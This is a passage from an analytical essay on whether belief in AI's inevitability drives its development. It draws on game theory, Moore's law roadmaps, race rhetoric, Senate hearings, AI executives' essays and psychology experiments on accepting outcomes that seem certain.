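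Now suppose that building alone is worth 12 instead of 8. Building is then better whatever the rival does, so expectations no longer matter. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the AI companies' position. With the numbers in the table, companies might only need a reliable way to check on each other to slow AI down, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to change the payoffs, for example with a law.

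Belief in inevitability also gives a company no reason to hurry unless it thinks that being first is an advantage, or that a rival would do the job worse. Sam Altman gave the second reason in May 2015, when he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

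Altman's email became public through a lawsuit, so it is better evidence of motive than a speech, although he was writing to a possible funder. OpenAI's success then put pressure on Google, which had not released its own chatbot to the public. Google announced a competitor about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. In this case, the belief that AI was coming anyway probably made it arrive sooner, perhaps by a few years.

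Legislators can get into a similar position. A senator who expects a bill to fail has little reason to spend months on it, and if enough senators think that way, the bill will fail.

### What kept Moore's law going?

Moore's law is the best-documented forecast that people helped to fulfil. Fisher and Severini describe it as the template for many later forecasts, including Kurzweil's, and Altman has written of a "Moore's Law for everything". In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year. He predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, about a thousand times the 1965 number. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

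This was physically possible because a transistor is a switch, and a smaller switch still works. If engineers shrink each side of a transistor to 70% of its length, its area falls to 49%, so about twice as many fit on a chip. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if the voltage falls in the same proportion as the length, the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre than before. Airliners can't be improved in the same way, because a smaller airliner carries fewer passengers.

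But no law of physics requires the doubling to take two years. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, light-sensitive coatings and inspection tools, which come from different companies and have to be ready together. A supplier has no customers if its product is ready two years early, and it may have lost them if the product is two years late.

The American semiconductor industry dealt with this by publishing roadmaps, starting in 1992. They listed target dimensions for chips over about the next fifteen years and what each kind of equipment would have to do in that time. Requirements that nobody knew how to meet appeared in red, so researchers could see where to work. The roadmap later became international, and the last edition in that series came out in 2016.

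Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The industry's roadmap projected a new generation of chips every three years, but companies treated this as a deadline to beat, and in the late 1990s they brought one out about every two. Chipmakers also paid to keep their suppliers on schedule. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to give ASML, one of these suppliers, about €1.4 billion for research.

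Another forecast by the same industry failed. The 2001 roadmap expected the fastest parts of a processor to run at more than 11 billion cycles per second by 2010, but most processors that year ran at 2 to 4 billion. Very small transistors leak current, so engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, and without lower voltages, faster chips would have overheated. The companies had the same incentives and coordinated in the same way as they did for transistor counts. Shared expectations could set the pace of progress only within the limits of physics.

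Nobody knows how quickly chips would have improved without the roadmaps. Progress would probably have been slower and less regular, since suppliers would have had to guess one another's timing. So Moore's law is good evidence that a forecast can affect when a technology arrives, but much weaker evidence that it can determine whether the technology arrives at all.

### Talking about a race

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, warned against describing AI development as a race between countries. They argued that this language could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because it makes cooperation look naive. It could also start a real race, in which developers would be tempted to neglect safety. They wanted people to describe AI as a shared project instead. They were arguing about risks and did not measure how race language affects policy.

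The atomic bomb is the usual precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. Technology and Society treats the letter as a model of how a warning can start a race to build what people fear, and points out that Germany never made a sustained effort to build an atomic bomb.

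Einstein's letter to Roosevelt achieved little at first. Roosevelt's uranium committee initially approved only $6,000 for materials, and the large programme followed British calculations that reached Washington in 1941. But fear of a German bomb motivated many of the scientists. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but nearly everyone else carried on. So a mistaken belief about a rival can help start a project that continues after the belief is corrected.

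Expectations of success can attract research funding without making the research succeed, as happened in an earlier race over AI. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers for artificial intelligence. Fear that Japan would succeed helped to win about $1 billion for the Pentagon's "machines that think" programme, but neither country got the machines it wanted.

### What senators and witnesses said

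*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Over 15 hours, 21 witnesses testified, many from technology companies. Leach sorted statements into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

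William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because the algorithms were public. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach infers that Altman assumed AI was inevitable, though he did not say so, because both options involved building it. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

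Leach argues that this belief led Blumenthal to conclude that there would be no legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI. But Blumenthal's record suggests that he had not given up on regulation. In September 2023, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced general-purpose models, though Congress did not pass the proposal. Blumenthal's gold-rush comparison also sounds like a complaint that there were too few rules.

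The hearings are weak evidence that senators got the idea of inevitability from industry. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally used the same image at the third, in September. Both were probably repeating a cliché. Leach has better evidence that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats about benefits. Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but said that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

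Leach also sees a contradiction when witnesses say that nobody can stop AI but that regulation could stifle it. The two claims are compatible if AI is bound to be developed somewhere and regulation affects only which country leads. Dally may have had this in mind when he asked the senators to preserve the American lead. On this view, inevitability would be an argument against strict national rules but not against an international agreement.

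### Essays by AI executives

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) searched for articles, blog posts and book chapters by 19 leading AI executives and investors, then analysed 14 texts by the seven who had written most. The labels applied to sentences included one for promising a near-utopian future and another for treating technology as the essential, main or inevitable engine of progress. Ten of the 14 texts contained both, but a text could receive the second label without calling progress inevitable.

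The writers also disagreed a great deal. The investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged no concerns about AI in his manifesto, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote about using law and politics to keep AI under society's control. Five of the seven expressed more faith in technology in their later text than in their earlier one. Pérez-Urbina cautions that a person's two texts may differ only because they were written for different audiences, but also attributes the shift partly to technical breakthroughs, investment and competition with China. If those factors did contribute, the optimistic essays were at least partly a result of the AI boom.

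*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. It finds that both make AGI look like the next stage of history rather than the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman, for example, sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked".

That phrase can also simply report that an experiment succeeded. The case is weaker still for Amodei. In the passage that Barkett relies on, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". The passage is mainly about political values, and it does not call even those inevitable. Two years later Amodei was asking for laws to slow AI down.

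Barkett draws on research about how promises attract the money, talent and legitimacy that help to fulfil them. Barkett accepts the simpler explanation an economist might give, that the essays reassure investors, but thinks they also establish the companies as the proper guardians of the future. Both explanations are plausible. Barkett acknowledges that the study does not show how readers responded, so we cannot tell from it whether anyone invested or changed jobs because of the essays.

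### Predictions with an "unless"

People who fear AI can sound as deterministic as those who promote it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless governments agree to halt or strictly control its development. Andreessen expects AI to bring abundance unless regulators and pessimists get in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI already does, expects AI to deepen inequality unless the communities it affects gain power over it.

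Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three deterministic because each presents a single course and a single remedy. But predicting that something will happen unless people act leaves the outcome to human choice, which a hard determinist would not do. Such a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts. If governments halted superintelligence because the institute had frightened them, the extinction it forecast would not happen, and nobody could check whether it would have happened without the halt.

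Official documents often call AI inevitable too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Yet France and Germany later voted for the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates many others. Believing that AI was inevitable did not stop them from regulating it, though it may have made them less likely to consider refusing it.

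According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who predicts that AI will transform society has to assume that machines are capable of intelligence that people could recognise, and that patterns from the distant past are a good guide to the future. The prediction also depends on innovation continuing to overcome obstacles faster than new ones appear, whereas some economists find that research is getting harder. Fisher and Severini think that technical expertise alone can't settle whether these assumptions are true.

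They also suspect that such forecasts support one another. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument from exponential trends and relied on surveys of experts instead, but many of those experts may have been thinking about those trends. In one survey, 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People who think AGI is a serious prospect are more likely to attend such conferences and to answer the survey.

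Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Altman's 2015 email fits this well. But Fisher and Severini argue from incentives and do not test the claim against companies' decisions. Their conclusion also holds only if those competitors would otherwise have held back, as in the example with a payoff of 8. If building alone has a higher payoff than mutual restraint, they would build whether or not they thought AGI was inevitable.

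### Do people come to accept what they think is certain?

Psychologists have tested something close to this, though the experiments described here did not concern AI. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different estimates of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win. People with a strong preference rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they had read that he was more likely to win, whether they supported or opposed him.

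Certainty seems to matter a great deal. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told participants that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the new limits would definitely take effect, and others that there was a small chance they would not. Compared with people who had read about no such plan, those who thought the limits were certain viewed them more favourably and cared less about driving fast. Those who thought there was a small chance the limits would not take effect showed the opposite pattern.

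Laurin (2018) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. People in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before. This was not a randomized experiment, but opinions about plastic bottles would not normally change much in a few days.

If people react to AI as they did to the speed limit, telling them that it is certain could weaken their opposition, while telling them that it is very likely could strengthen it. They may well not react the same way, because a speed limit is a single rule that takes effect on a set date, whereas AI arrives gradually and people can go on opposing parts of it. Participants also gave only opinions and did not have to decide whether to fund a laboratory or sponsor a bill. A direct test would randomly assign legislators' staff to read that AGI is certain, probable or undecided, then measure how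 much work they were willing to put into regulating it.

### Does determinism serve the powerful?

In a 1998 essay in MIT Technology Review, the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised prophets of inevitability. He thought their motive was obvious, since people who claim to know the future can sell books and lectures about it. Their audience is comforted by thinking that the future is already settled. Winner feared that people who ought to decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology would then leave the decision to others, and he warned that a trend probably will be inescapable if everyone thinks it is.

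The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) describes an essay that Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling wrote for UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. They argue that power over technological choices is concentrated among interests that find it convenient for technology's course to look predetermined. They want governments to reveal those interests, support a wider range of technologies and give the public more say.

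Their charge plausibly explains why some people repeat the claim. A company that calls its product inevitable seems less responsible for the harm it does, and its opponents seem to be wasting their time. Altman's remark that technology happens because it is possible has this effect, whatever he meant by it.

But a claim can be true even if the speaker benefits from it. A company that sells flood defences profits when people fear floods, but the risk of flooding may still be real. The speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. The same applies to critics, since scholars who study how society shapes technology also benefit if people think society has a lot of influence over it.

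Determinism can be inconvenient for the powerful. Workers who hear that AI will certainly take their jobs may vote for politicians who promise to tax or restrict it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which gives some of the starkest warnings about where AI is heading, wants governments to stop the companies building it.

Winner has also criticised scholars on his own side of the debate. In a later essay quoted in Technology and Society, he said their ideas were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for illuminating current ones. The studies of hearings and essays are also limited, because they record what executives and senators said but not why. A senator who calls AI unstoppable may be giving a reason for doing nothing, an excuse for it, or an accurate description of how colleagues will vote. To tell these apart, researchers would need private records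 like Altman's email, or cases where someone changed their mind about inevitability and then acted differently.
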